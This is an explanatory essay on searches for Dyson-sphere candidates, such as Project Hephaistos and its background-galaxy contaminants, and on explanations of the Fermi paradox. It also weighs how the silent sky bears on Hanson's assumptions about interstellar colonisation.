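Astronomers have also searched for energy collectors around single stars. In 2024 Project Hephaistos selected seven candidates from about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. All were small, cool stars called M dwarfs. Each gave off far more mid-infrared radiation than expected, about 7 to 17% of its total output, and showed no sign of the young dust that usually explains such an excess.

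WISE, which supplied the infrared data, can't separate objects that appear very close together, because it blurs a point of light into a spot 6 to 12 arcseconds wide in its two longest wavelength bands. A distant dusty galaxy almost directly behind a star would therefore make the star look warm. Radio surveys soon found sources near three of the candidates, although M dwarfs seldom give off steady radio waves that we can detect. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) examined one of these sources more closely, as a possible background galaxy.

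*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes a test that needs no new telescope time. The Gaia satellite measures stars' positions very precisely. If the infrared light comes from a slightly different position than the candidate star, the star isn't its source.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then settled two cases directly with the James Webb Space Telescope, finding a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The star was brighter at a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres, but the galaxy was brighter at 10 and 15 micrometres. A structure around the star would have looked like a single point at every wavelength. Another paper in the series, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), now treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for the original seven candidates and three later ones.

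Seven out of 5 million is about one star in 700,000. The strangest stars in so large a sample will include even very rare coincidences. The same caution applies to the 54 candidates from another search in 2024, which *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) mentions in a review of possible detections.

### Three explanations for the silence

The lack of any sign of other civilisations, despite the age and size of the universe, is known as the Fermi paradox. The simplest explanation is that there are few or none. Ivliev reports an argument by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that our uncertainty about biology already makes this plausible. For example, someone might think it equally likely that there are on average 100 civilisations per galaxy or one per ten million galaxies. The expected number is then 50 per galaxy, but there is a 50% chance that ours has no other civilisation.

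Corbet suggests that civilisations are fairly common but that their technology levels off not far above ours. He assumes about 100,000 of them in the Galaxy, none able or willing to enclose a star. Each might send out probes at a thousandth of light speed, and lose interest after finding about 100 others much like itself. Finding that many would take less than 2 million years and cover about a thousandth of the Galaxy.

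In support, Corbet cites signs that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. These are weak reasons to expect a permanent limit on all civilisations. A limit on technology also doesn't explain why the probes stop, since even at that speed they could cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years, 1% of its age. Corbet says the weakest part of his argument may be that it needs every civilisation to stop exploring. If each of 100,000 civilisations independently had a 99.99% chance of stopping, the chance that they all stopped would be about 1 in 22,000.

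Ivliev proposes that expansion would be quiet. A civilisation with advanced AI and factories in space could send small probes to nearby stars as backups, in case a disaster destroyed its home. This would take very few resources. A few probes and archives around each star would give off far too little heat for us to notice, so searches for galaxies full of waste heat can't rule this out.

But quiet expansion alone doesn't explain why we haven't found a probe here. Ivliev accepts this, and concludes that no old civilisation near enough to reach us ever got that far. So his proposal also requires such civilisations to be rare, and it requires their probes to copy themselves only a limited number of times. If the probes vary and nobody enforces that limit, Hanson's argument applies to them, and those that use more resources to spread faster will take over.

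Rarity is currently the best of the three explanations, because it explains why we have seen neither waste heat nor probes without requiring every civilisation to behave alike. The evidence from probes is weaker than the evidence from waste heat, because people have searched very little of the Solar System for small artefacts.

### How far the silence counts against Hanson

The lack of any sign of other civilisations tests Hanson's assumptions only if some civilisation besides ours has reached the stars. If none has, we can't use that lack of evidence to infer how civilisations behave once they get there.

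Suppose there is a 50% chance that other civilizations arose near enough and early enough for us to notice their expansion. Suppose also that, if they did, the chance of a silent sky is 10% if Hanson's assumptions hold and 80% if they fail. A forecaster who gave Hanson's assumptions a 5% chance before looking at the sky should then lower that estimate to about 3%. If there was only a 1% chance that other civilizations arose, the estimate should stay at almost exactly 5%.

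A fast frontier is also hard to see coming. At 99% of light speed, it arrives shortly after the light that shows it started. If it started a billion light-years away, we would have about 10 million years of warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, it would already have reached us from about 97% of the starting places and times that we could now see. At a tenth of light speed, the figure is 0.1%. So the faster Hanson's colonists travel, the less we learn from not seeing them in the distance, and the more we have to rely on the fact that they aren't here.

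The silence doesn't affect all his assumptions equally.

| Assumption | What the silence suggests, if other civilisations exist |
|---|---|
| Light-speed limit | Slight support, since faster travel would make the lack of visitors more surprising |
| Mature technology | Some evidence against it, if "mature" means good enough for interstellar travel |
| Scattered, scarce oases | Slight evidence against it, since nobody seems to be using most starlight |
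| Costly but possible travel | The strongest evidence against any of them, since travel may be too hard |
| Cheap defence | Almost nothing |
| Varied colonists | Some evidence against it, since a single fast group would be enough to start a race |
| Failed coordination | Some evidence against it, for the same reason |
| No aliens in the way | Support, at least nearby |

The 1998 version is easier to reconcile with a sky that shows no signs of colonisation than the 2008 version, because it predicts that colonists leave most resources unused and move on. That prediction also makes the forecast harder to test, since a region they have abandoned could look much like one they never reached. Hanson suggested checking whether the oases that allow the fastest growth are missing, with rubbish left in their place, and looking for a distant visible wall where the colonised region begins.
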